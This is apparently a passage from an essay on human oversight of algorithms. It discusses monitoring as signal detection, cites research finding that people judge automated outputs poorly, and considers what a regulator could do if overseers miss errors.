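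*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection and distinguishes whether the relevant cues are available from whether the overseer can notice them. The bank's loan record lacks the relevant cue because it never mentions the postcode. The syrup calculation does include the cue, the faulty division in step 3, but only a test with readers can show whether they can notice it.

A more basic objection is that people may be unable to provide the oversight such laws require, however good the display. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people are bad at judging algorithms' outputs and deciding when to override them. Its examples include police in London, who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. If a well-run study found that overseers missed half the errors even with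 the best available record, a regulator could no longer rely much on the overseers' approval and would have to require other protections or restrict the system's use.
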